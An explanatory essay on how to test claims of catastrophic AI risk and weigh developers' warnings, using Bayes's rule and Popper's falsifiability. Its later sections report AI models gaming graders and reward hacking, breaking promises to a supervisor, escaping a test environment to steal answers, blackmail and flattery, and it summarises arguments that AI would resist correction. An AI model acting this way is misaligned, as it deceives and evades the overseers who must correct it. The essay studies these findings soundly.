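# How to test claims about catastrophic AI risk and weigh warnings from developers

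## What is being claimed, and what it means to weigh evidence for it

Some of the people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems say that the technology could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. These insiders are current or former employees of the labs, the few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that develop such systems. Many well-informed people disagree. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the claim "very unlikely and speculative" in a 2024 interview that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues quote in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Nobody can settle the dispute by counting past cases, because there are none and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. That leaves two harder questions: what else could count as evidence, and how much a listener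 should be swayed by the fact that a warning comes from an insider.

### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. The word "permanent" matters most. It excludes terrible disasters such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month or an engineered disease that kills millions, because the survivors could recover and still decide their future. The definition closely follows the wording of a question that Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

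Other writers define catastrophe differently, which can change whether a given future counts as one. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish four grades of outcome: extinction; near-extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years; loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people considerable freedom in private life. They count only the first three as a failure to survive. A future in which machines govern forever and people live pleasantly under them would therefore be survival by their definition, but an AI catastrophe by the one above. Swoboda and colleagues reserve "existential risk" for extinction alone, after finding that both alarmed writers and sceptics switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether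 they mean the same thing.

The same problem affects p(doom), slang for a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe. The number is hard to interpret unless the person also specifies which outcome, by when, and on what assumptions (for instance, that someone builds superhuman AI, or that governments do nothing to slow it). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the odds of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%, a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists among company leaders' warnings. His wording includes disasters from which humanity recovers and doesn't specify a date by which they would happen.

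A low figure needs the same scrutiny. The essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, by a critic of the most pessimistic school, gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, but this covers only misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from what its makers intended) killing or disempowering everyone. The critic adds perhaps 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The total for every route is therefore over 10%.

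Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. In their 2023 survey each respondent answered one of three versions of the extinction question.

| Event in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
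| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of an AI system and dying of it is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second event cannot be more probable than the first. The group that read about it still gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. (The means sit so far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.)

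Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, but these people had chosen to attend, and they answered an adapted version of the first question, with an added parenthesis that included the word "unimpeded". For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the original question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' answer is probably better read as a reflection of the debate than as a further opinion in it, because they learn from human writing.

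### The argument and the usual reply

In its shortest form, as Cappelen and colleagues state it, the argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Swoboda and colleagues set out the steps behind the second premise. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a capable system may pursue something its makers didn't intend. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and protects the goal from change, so it is likely to adopt these as goals too. Theorists call this tendency instrumental convergence. AI that can improve AI may quickly surpass human ability. When people notice the mismatch between the system's goals and their own and try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist, and by then it plans and persuades better than they do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares,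 whom the critic with the 2.6% was answering, think this is about as obvious as a human losing at chess to a strong program. Misuse is a separate route that doesn't require the AI to disobey. For example, a person could use AI to help make a pathogen.

The usual reply is that progress comes gradually and people correct mistakes as they go. Optimists cite nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, and argue that most feared disasters never happened because people, companies and governments adjusted. An AI system would also need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which gives people many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues think this argument is weak once there is a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond people's in nearly every field, because it could earn money, copy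 itself and hack its way to whatever humans withheld. They see more promise in earlier chances, but these depend on developers recognising a dangerous system in advance and on rivals all agreeing not to build it.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive advanced AI. A scientific barrier could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful systems are built, their goals could keep them from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do not. Any one of these would be enough, so anyone who expects catastrophe has to expect all four to fail.

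Much of the disagreement between the argument and the reply is about whether early errors will be small enough to learn from. When a bridge collapses, engineers survive to study the failure. Trial and error would also work for AI if dangerous aims showed up first in weak systems and the fixes still held as systems grew stronger. It would fail if a system behaved well until it was too strong for people to correct.

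### The public warnings

- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, announces that he will leave Google, mainly, as Swoboda and colleagues report, to criticise it freely.
- 30 May 2023: three lab chiefs and many scientists put their names to a single sentence about extinction, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announces in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
- 4 June 2024: thirteen present and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, publish the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
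- 2026, before September: Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic with a warning and Alex Turner leaves Google DeepMind over "killer drones", according to Down To Earth.
- July 2026: more than a thousand lab employees sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request to the US government.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Nolan reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

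### Four things in one warning

A single warning can contain a statement of what the speaker believes, a report of facts the speaker learned on the job, a forecast, and a demand for action. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains all four, and each needs a different check.

The signers write that they understand the serious risks of AI, up to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Ordinary evidence can help show whether these thirteen people believe this, such as what they tell friends, whether their accounts stay the same over the years, and what they have given up. A private message in which one of them called the danger nonsense would be strong evidence that the person was insincere, but hardly any evidence that the danger isn't real.

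They also allege that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how adequate the safeguards are, and that broad confidentiality agreements block employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies themselves. These claims are already true or false, whatever AI does later. Colleagues can confirm or deny them, and a court or a journalist can get hold of the written contracts and other documents. Insiders have their greatest advantage over outsiders in knowing facts of this kind.

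The forecast about extinction is harder to pin down because "potentially" gives no probability or date, so humanity's survival through any given year could not refute it. The letter also contains a narrower forecast, that the public cannot rely on all the companies to share what they know voluntarily. That forecast could fail, and anyone can check it by comparing what the companies publish with what later comes out by other means.

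There are also four demands: no agreements that bar criticism of the company over risk; an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against staff who go public after other processes have failed. A demand is neither true nor false, so one has to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks under each forecast one finds plausible. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand could still support these four, because employees would use the same channel to report smaller hazards. The case for a worldwide ban on advanced AI depends much more on the forecast.

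Readers and headline writers often mistake one part of a claim for another. The 2023 sentence is a demand that the world make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't estimate how large the risk is, yet in the headline of its own release, the Center for AI Safety wrote that scientists were warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The Los Angeles Times reported that the July 2026 signers urged a global slowdown, but they asked for the tools that would make one possible.

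### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how much a person should change their mind after an observation. It is simplest in odds, the chance that a claim is true set against the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. If the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 3, multiplying them gives posterior odds of 3 to 9, or 1 to 3. The probability that the claim is true has risen from 10% to 25%.

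Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose that, of a hundred claims like this one, ten are true and ninety are false, and that the observation occurs for 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. It then occurs for six true claims and eighteen false ones, so six of the twenty-four claims with the observation are true, or 25%. If the percentages were 6% and 2% instead, the observation would be rarer, but the ratio would still be 3 and the answer still 25%.

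An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change how probable we think the claim is, however vivid the observation. If a lab would call its new model safe whether or not it was, the announcement is no evidence of safety. Similarly, one employee's resignation is not by itself evidence of danger if some employees would resign in alarm at any lab in any year, whatever the real danger.

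The strength of evidence for a claim depends on the ratio between how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. People often ask only whether the evidence fits the claim. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026 that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. For the narrow claim that present models sometimes escape their restrictions, the ratio is very large, since the event could hardly have happened if the claim were false. The ratio is much smaller for the claim that AI will end in catastrophe. People who accept the argument for catastrophe expected systems to do harmful things in pursuit of a goal, but people who accept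 the reply also expected failures, followed by repair, and they can add that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. The exact ratio depends on how likely each side would have considered such a breach beforehand, and estimates made afterwards are a poor guide to that.

Two people can agree on a ratio and still disagree about the claim. With the same ratio of 3, a listener who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, while the first listener ended at 25%. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so a second independent observation with a ratio of 3 would move the first listener from 25% to 50%. A colleague who only repeats what the first witness said adds no new evidence, so the listener would stay at 25%.

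The rule also applies when the observation in the example fails to appear. The ratio is then 40% divided by 80%, or one half, and the listener should drop from 10% to about 5%. A listener who counts a warning as evidence of danger should therefore count its absence as some evidence against danger, provided the warning was just as free to appear.

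## Whether claims about AI catastrophe can be falsified

Critics often dismiss talk of AI catastrophe as unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it. This is true of some warnings about AI but not all, and the same goes for reassurances.

### Popper's criterion and its complications

The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory. In his lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) traces the idea to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired the theories of Marx, Freud and Alfred Adler and saw them confirmed everywhere. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory could explain both by feelings of inferiority, since one man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could explain both just as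 easily. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory would fail to explain, and he came to see this as their weakness.

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers photographed the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift, but a clear absence of it would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. Similarly, a severe test is one that a claim would probably have failed if it were false. Bayes's rule leads to the same conclusion. An Adlerian could explain each new patient whether or not Adler was right, so one more explained patient had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence for Adler's theory.

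Whether an observation can contradict a claim depends partly on the claim's logical form. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans refutes "some swan will someday be black", because the black one may live in a place or a year that nobody has checked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes this point with "unicorns exist". A single case can refute an "all" claim but not prove it, and can prove a "some" claim but not refute it. Adding a place and a date makes a "some" claim refutable, since anyone can check for a black swan on a certain lake on 1 May.

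Claims about probability are hard to test this way. Twenty heads in a row don't contradict the claim that a coin is fair, because a fair coin will do this about once in a million attempts. Popper accepted that no finite run of results strictly contradicts a probability, but he proposed that scientists treat an extremely improbable result as a refutation if they can reproduce it at will. This rule works for coins and gas molecules, but not for an event that can happen only once.

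A theory also rarely yields a prediction by itself. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem illustrates this with Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Physicists derived from it that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. According to Duhem, this showed that at least one of a group of assumptions was wrong, including some about how water and air act on the projectiles, but it didn't show which. He thought physicists could have rebuilt a projectile theory to fit the result if they had cared to. Philosophers call the extra premises needed to derive a prediction auxiliary assumptions, and people usually blame these when the prediction fails. The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we can hold on to any statement,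 whatever happens, if we change enough of the others.

Sometimes it is right to blame an auxiliary assumption. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Duhem offered no rule for deciding when to keep a theory and blame an auxiliary assumption. As Milena Ivanova explains, he left the choice to the scientist's intuition, though later philosophers have proposed rules.

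Imre Lakatos's proposal, to judge a whole research programme over time, is the most useful one here. A programme has a core of ideas that its followers protect and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its followers only adjust it to explain what others have already found.

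### Five sentences about AI

The five sentences below can all come up in one conversation about AI risk, but they differ greatly in what could refute them.

| Sentence | What would refute it | If the feared outcome came about |
|---|---|---|
| "AI could kill us all" | No course of events | It would prove the sentence, with nobody alive to know |
| "More than 10% within ten years" | Nothing outright | Nobody would be alive, and a forecast of 1% would have allowed for it too |
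| "If superintelligence is built with present methods, everyone dies" | People living on after someone builds one that way | Nobody would be alive to record that it was right |
| "By the end of 2028, an AI system acting against its instructions will black out a city" | The date passing without such a blackout | Nearly everyone would be alive to record it |
| "Trial and error will keep AI safe" | One AI catastrophe | Extinction would leave nobody to record the refutation |

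"AI could kill us all" asserts that something is possible without setting a deadline, so survival can't refute it. The same is true of the claim qualified by "potentially" in the 2024 letter. The denial, "AI could never kill us all", is falsifiable in principle, but only extinction would refute it directly. Two people who disagree about whether such a catastrophe is possible therefore can't settle the matter by waiting. They would need a well-tested general law, such as one limiting how capable a machine can become.

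Evan Hubinger's estimate has the form of the second sentence, and its deadline makes it only slightly easier to test. If the estimate is taken at its lowest, exactly 10%, it implies a 90% chance of surviving the ten years, while a rival estimate of 1% implies a 99% chance. Someone who first found the two estimates equally credible would, after ten years of survival, still give the higher one a 48% chance of being right. If the higher estimate had been 99%, the same ten years would have cut that chance from 50% to 1%. A moderate forecast of a single event is hard to discredit, which is one reason to score forecasters on many questions instead.

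The third sentence is close to the title and thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has the form of a natural law because it rules out people surviving alongside a superintelligence built with present methods. By Popper's criterion, that makes it a bold, falsifiable claim. But the only direct test is to build such a superintelligence, and nobody would survive the test if the sentence is true. The terms also need to be defined in advance. If people were still alive a year after someone announced a superintelligence, a defender could reply that the machine wasn't really superintelligent, that its makers had used new methods, or that everyone would die later. Without a deadline, that last reply would make the claim impossible to refute by observation.

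The blackout prediction is the easiest to check and perhaps the least informative. If 2028 ends without such a blackout, the prediction is false, but that counts against the argument for catastrophe only if the argument implied the blackout. The forecaster may have just underestimated the people who protect power grids. This is another case of Duhem's problem, because the more assumptions a forecaster needs to get from the theory to the event, the less the outcome tests the theory.

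The reassurance that trial and error will keep AI safe is hardly easier to test than the warnings. Smaller disasters don't refute it, because its supporters expect some. If people permanently lost control of AI, witnesses could establish that control had been lost, but not that people would never regain it. A more testable version is that every dangerous tendency will appear first in systems too weak to do great harm, and that the remedies will keep working as systems grow stronger. A remedy that worked on weak models but failed on stronger ones would count against this version, and such a failure could be observed before a catastrophe.

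### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in AI progress, accused the two writers of having an untestable theory. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), they argue against the book from six premises.

1. The book's thesis is about what present training methods produce: AI systems with preferences very unlike ours, which will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them once they are stronger than we are.
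2. Present methods have already produced many systems, so a theory about these methods should yield testable predictions about those systems. (Barnett and colleagues don't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable.)
3. The book makes no such predictions. Its main chapter on the subject spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two fictional aliens and over 1,400 on an invented AI company, and cites almost no research on real systems.
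4. What we see of real systems goes against the thesis. Millions of people use them every day, in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone, as the theory would most naturally predict.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this evidence. Developers trained the models to sound friendly, they argue, so friendly talk reveals little about what a model is really after.
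6. They have a history of such replies. They foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and afterwards they argued that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory only ever explains things after the fact. In Lakatos's terms, they are describing a degenerating programme.

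The fourth premise is doubtful. S.K., a forum user who answers the essay line by line, points out that no known model could survive without people or take over, so a model that tried to destroy humanity would gain nothing by it. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period when AI is too weak to kill us or resist correction from a later period when it could do both. If their theory predicts an attack only in the later period, the absence of one today is about equally likely whether the theory is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In that case, the absence of an attack doesn't refute the theory, but current evidence can't give it much support either.

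Yet Yudkowsky and Soares do cite the behavior of current models as evidence for their theory. Their online appendix lists six kinds of misconduct by real models, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update, and they write that the list looks just like what their theory predicts. If misconduct supports the theory, its absence has to count against it, as the absence of warnings does, though perhaps by less. Suppose that a serious incident has a 6% chance of occurring in any month if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. An incident then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the theory. A quiet month has a ratio of 94 to 98, or 0.96, so it would take about 26 independent quiet months to cancel one incident. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently give an incident far more weight than a quiet month, but they have to give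 quiet months some weight. The incidents would also be stronger evidence if they had said beforehand roughly how many to expect.

On the fifth premise, Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's good behaviour. A colleague who brings cookies to the office may be generous, or may be plotting to poison everyone. But nobody has spent months rewarding the colleague for seeming generous, and we have long experience of why people bring cookies to work. When developers have trained a model to say that it is friendly, it is about as likely to say so whether or not it is, so the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1. What a model does with real tools and real access is better evidence, and Barnett and colleagues' argument is stronger there. They also call the hostile explanation implausible because nothing specific supports it. That is a judgement about prior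 odds, and a testable theory can also have low prior odds.

The sixth premise would be the most damaging if it were wholly true. Matthew Barnett had already made a similar complaint in a forum exchange that began in 2024, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defended the pessimists' record. By Kokotajlo's account, the pessimists had said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, while nearly everyone else said that it wasn't coming and would be harmless if it did. He said that as evidence mounted, the others conceded that it was coming but complained that the rest of the claim was unfalsifiable. He has a point, because the pessimists risked being wrong when they predicted powerful AI. But optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted it too, so the successful prediction is little evidence that powerful AI kills.

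### Whether the end is easier to predict than the path

According to Barnett, Yudkowsky answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. For example, the chess program Stockfish will beat a beginner, but nobody can predict the moves it will use. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though it may do so at any moment.

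Barnett accepts that such cases exist but denies that AI is known to be one of them. Chemists can predict the final state of a reaction because they have strong theory and long experience, and Stockfish has a record of games. No such record exists for superintelligences, so confidence in predictions about them needs another basis. Barnett also thinks the chess comparison relies on several unstated assumptions: that people and AI are in a contest only one side can win, that all humans form one player and all AI systems the other, that the AI wants to win, and that winning means killing the loser.

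Someone who can predict an outcome can usually also predict some of what will happen before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes will find it next month, and anyone with a climate forecast for 2100 also has one for 2070. A chess spectator who can't predict any single move can still predict that a beginner's position will get worse against a stronger player. So it is fair to ask pessimists what their theory implies will happen before a catastrophe, but not to ask them to forecast next year's AI products.

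Some defenders reply that there may be few such consequences, which makes the danger more serious. In a comment under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader argues that the relevant behaviour may not appear, or may be trivially easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The reader calls the case logical rather than empirical, and says it is silly to object that it lacks empirical evidence. It's true that one can't refute a valid argument by pointing out that its conclusion hasn't happened yet. But the support it gives its conclusion depends on how probable its premises are. If an argument needs five independent premises and each has a probability of 90%, together they support the conclusion only to 59%, though several separate routes to disaster would raise the figure. Researchers can also study some of the premises now, such as whether training gives a model the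 goals that its developers intended.

### Whether two theories can be equally untestable

Kokotajlo's main reply to Barnett was that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. He argued that calling a theory unfalsifiable means it makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is just as unfalsifiable. If the catastrophe theory and the reassuring theory make the same predictions until it is too late, this doesn't show that the reassuring one is true. An honest critic would instead say that they find catastrophe less likely to begin with and don't expect to see anything that changes their mind.

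Another participant objected that a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its denial is falsifiable, and gave the example of "Jesus will come again" and "Jesus will not come again". His return tomorrow would prove the second sentence false, but no finite period without a return could prove the first one false. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who believes the first must give some probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against it. He added that requiring observations to strictly contradict a theory would rule out good science too, because almost any observation has some tiny probability under the leading theories of cosmology.

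They were using "falsifiable" in different senses. Under Popper's criterion, a statement is falsifiable if an observation could contradict it, and a single counterexample can contradict an "all" statement but not a "some" statement. Bayesian evidence compares a claim with an alternative, so a likelihood ratio of 3 for one theory is a ratio of one third for its rival. Kokotajlo is right in the Bayesian sense. For the same reason, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence for the optimists' view if the pessimists also expected it.

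Evidence cannot favour either of two theories if both give every observation the same probability, but a vague theory usually gives different probabilities from its rival. Suppose optimists say a safety technique has a 90% chance of still working on the next generation of models, while pessimists say it could go either way (50%). If the technique works, the odds shift towards the optimists by a factor of 1.8 (90% divided by 50%). If it fails, they shift towards the pessimists by a factor of 5 (50% divided by 10%). The optimists have taken the larger risk by making the firmer prediction. The pessimists would gain more from a failure if they had firmly predicted it.

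Kokotajlo did think the charge of unfalsifiability was useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything that could set them apart from their listeners, while good forecasters look for disagreements and bet on them. By this measure, he rated Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute above the average intellectual and below some others who worry about AI. He thought that both he and Barnett had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

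### Whether a claim that is hard to check is probably false

Popper thought that an untestable theory could be true, but that empirical evidence could not support it. He considered much of what Freud and Adler had said important, and thought it might one day form part of a testable psychology. He also thought that nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths.

Barnett and colleagues go further and compare the book's method to theology, with its ultrapowerful beings, long chains of abstract reasoning and end of the world. The resemblance may be a reason for caution, but one of Popper's examples shows how such resemblances can mislead. According to Popper, Galileo rejected the lunar theory of the tides, which was correct, because it sounded like the astrologers' teaching that the heavens influence events on Earth.

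Counting untestability as evidence against a claim also faces a logical objection. If the claim that AI will destroy humanity can't be tested, neither can the claim that it won't, so untestability would count against both.

### How much more a confident claim needs

Barnett's best argument, which none of these replies refutes, is that a model of the world good enough to support very high confidence in catastrophe should also be good enough to make some new, checkable prediction before the catastrophe happens. He agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He disagreed with people who put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development; he would put it below 20%.

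Bayes's rule shows how strong the reasons for a change in confidence must be. Raising the probability of AI catastrophe from 10% to 80% moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, so the reasons must together multiply the odds by 36. Three independent observations, each three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, would multiply them by only 27. A theoretical argument could also raise the odds if its premises are secure. Confident reassurance can require even stronger reasons, since going from 10% to 0.1% means dividing the odds by 111. Barnett would start below 10% because past technologies have mostly turned out well, but pessimists would dispute that AI belongs with them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the starting probability, which neither side can take for granted.

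One participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's colleagues seemed to have grown more pessimistic over the years. If observations had caused this, the opposite observations would have made them less pessimistic, so their theory must have implied predictions all along. Another participant, who shares much of the pessimism, said he had become more pessimistic mainly because other researchers kept giving poor reasons for their hopes. From this he predicted that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of how to align AI. This prediction could turn out false, but it is a weak test of the pessimists' theory because many optimists expect the same. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, credit the improvement in OpenAI's models to years of finding and patching problems, without any such theory.

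Kokotajlo then asked Barnett whether the complaint applied to him too. Kokotajlo described his views as similar to the institute's but less extreme. He thought literal extinction was less than 50% likely, but something comparably bad was more than 50% likely. Barnett said he would not tend to call these views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years.

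## Predictions that can be checked before any catastrophe

Barnett wanted a theory that confidently predicts catastrophe to also predict something people could check in time. Parts of the argument for catastrophe are easier to check this way than the whole. The argument starts from claims about what training does to AI systems and how trained systems behave, and researchers can test some of those claims on existing systems.

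### From an argument to a prediction

The method has four steps.

1. Split the argument into links, the separate claims that must all hold for the conclusion to follow.
2. For each link, work out what people should observe in present systems if it holds.
3. Write the prediction down with a date, a named test and a threshold, so that nobody can argue afterwards about whether it came true.
4. Ask how probable the same result is on the rival view.

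A prediction helps decide between two views only if they give it different probabilities. Suppose a pessimist predicts that in 2027 some AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) will do harm against its instructions. An optimist who expects failures to occur and then be fixed will predict this too. If both give it a 99% chance, the event would not favor either view over the other.

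The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo made severe testing a general standard of evidence in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). By that standard, a result supports a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse fit had the claim been false. A chatbot's friendly talk doesn't qualify, because developers trained it to talk that way. Mayo doesn't rely on Bayes's rule, but both approaches lead to the practical advice to look for a result that one side expects and the other doesn't.

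The table applies the first two steps to the argument for catastrophe and adds what a rival would expect.

| Link | What to look for now | What an optimist expects |
|---|---|---|
| Training gives systems aims that their developers didn't intend | Models follow the program that scores them, even against their developers | Models follow their developers |
| Systems act on those aims | Cheating that persists from one model to the next | Cheating that fades as developers repair it |
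| Good conduct doesn't carry over to new situations | Good conduct only in cases like those used in training | Good conduct in both |
| A strong enough system can no longer be corrected | Perhaps nothing | Correction keeps working |

### Whose approval a model is after

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The resulting model might do what its users want, or it might do whatever it predicts will score well. Users can't tell which from ordinary use as long as the grader rewards what they want, because the behaviour is the same in both cases.

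Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Then both wrote code, and the researchers compared how often the style appeared:

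gap = rate when the grader wants the style and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model favours the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither copy had more reason than the other to choose a given style. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it usually identified that party. The method did worse with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

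They then examined four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more at the late stages than at the early ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little. The rise was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

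Another experiment tested honesty instead of matters of taste. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
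|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This was a fairly severe test, because the researchers expected the gap to widen with training, and a flat or shrinking gap would have counted against them. Anyone who thinks training simply instils what developers intend should have expected a gap near zero or a negative one. The result therefore favours the pessimists on this link, at least for this kind of training. It doesn't refute an optimist who relies on safety training to correct the tendency, because these versions had none. The 9% is also some evidence for the optimist, since the late version mostly kept its promises once it had learned that honesty was rewarded, though pessimists will question whether it would do so where no grader is watching.

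### How often agents cheat

If models act on an aim such as the grader's approval, they should sometimes cheat. Researchers use the term reward hacking for getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing the task. The non-profit METR, which tests advanced models, saw models from several developers do this more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) rejects the explanation that the models misunderstood what users wanted, because they disavowed cheating when asked about it.

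By December 2026, some models rarely cheated in tests. Gray Swan, a safety startup, ran leading models through 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

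A pessimist might have predicted in the summer that even the best model would still cheat in more than 5% of runs on this test in December, giving that an 80% chance, while an optimist gave it 40%. The prediction would have failed. The pessimist had allowed a 20% chance of that and the optimist 60%, so the odds on the pessimist's view of this link should fall to a third of what they were. The differences between developers' results also count against any claim that present methods inevitably produce frequent cheating, but they are less reassuring to someone who worries about the least careful developer.

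The imaginary forecasters would have had to name their test, though. Rates are much higher on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's own test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% for Opus 5.5, the best result, then 39% for the next best model, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. On CheatBench the pessimist's 5% prediction would have come true. Results also depend on how cheating is defined and detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating if it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It uses another AI model to look for cases and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

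A low rate is also weaker evidence about a model's aims than about its conduct. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.5 assumed a conflict between users and the grader was a test, and wrote the code that users would prefer. A model that seeks approval will behave honestly if it thinks the test rewards honesty. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs through training instead of telling it what the grader wanted.

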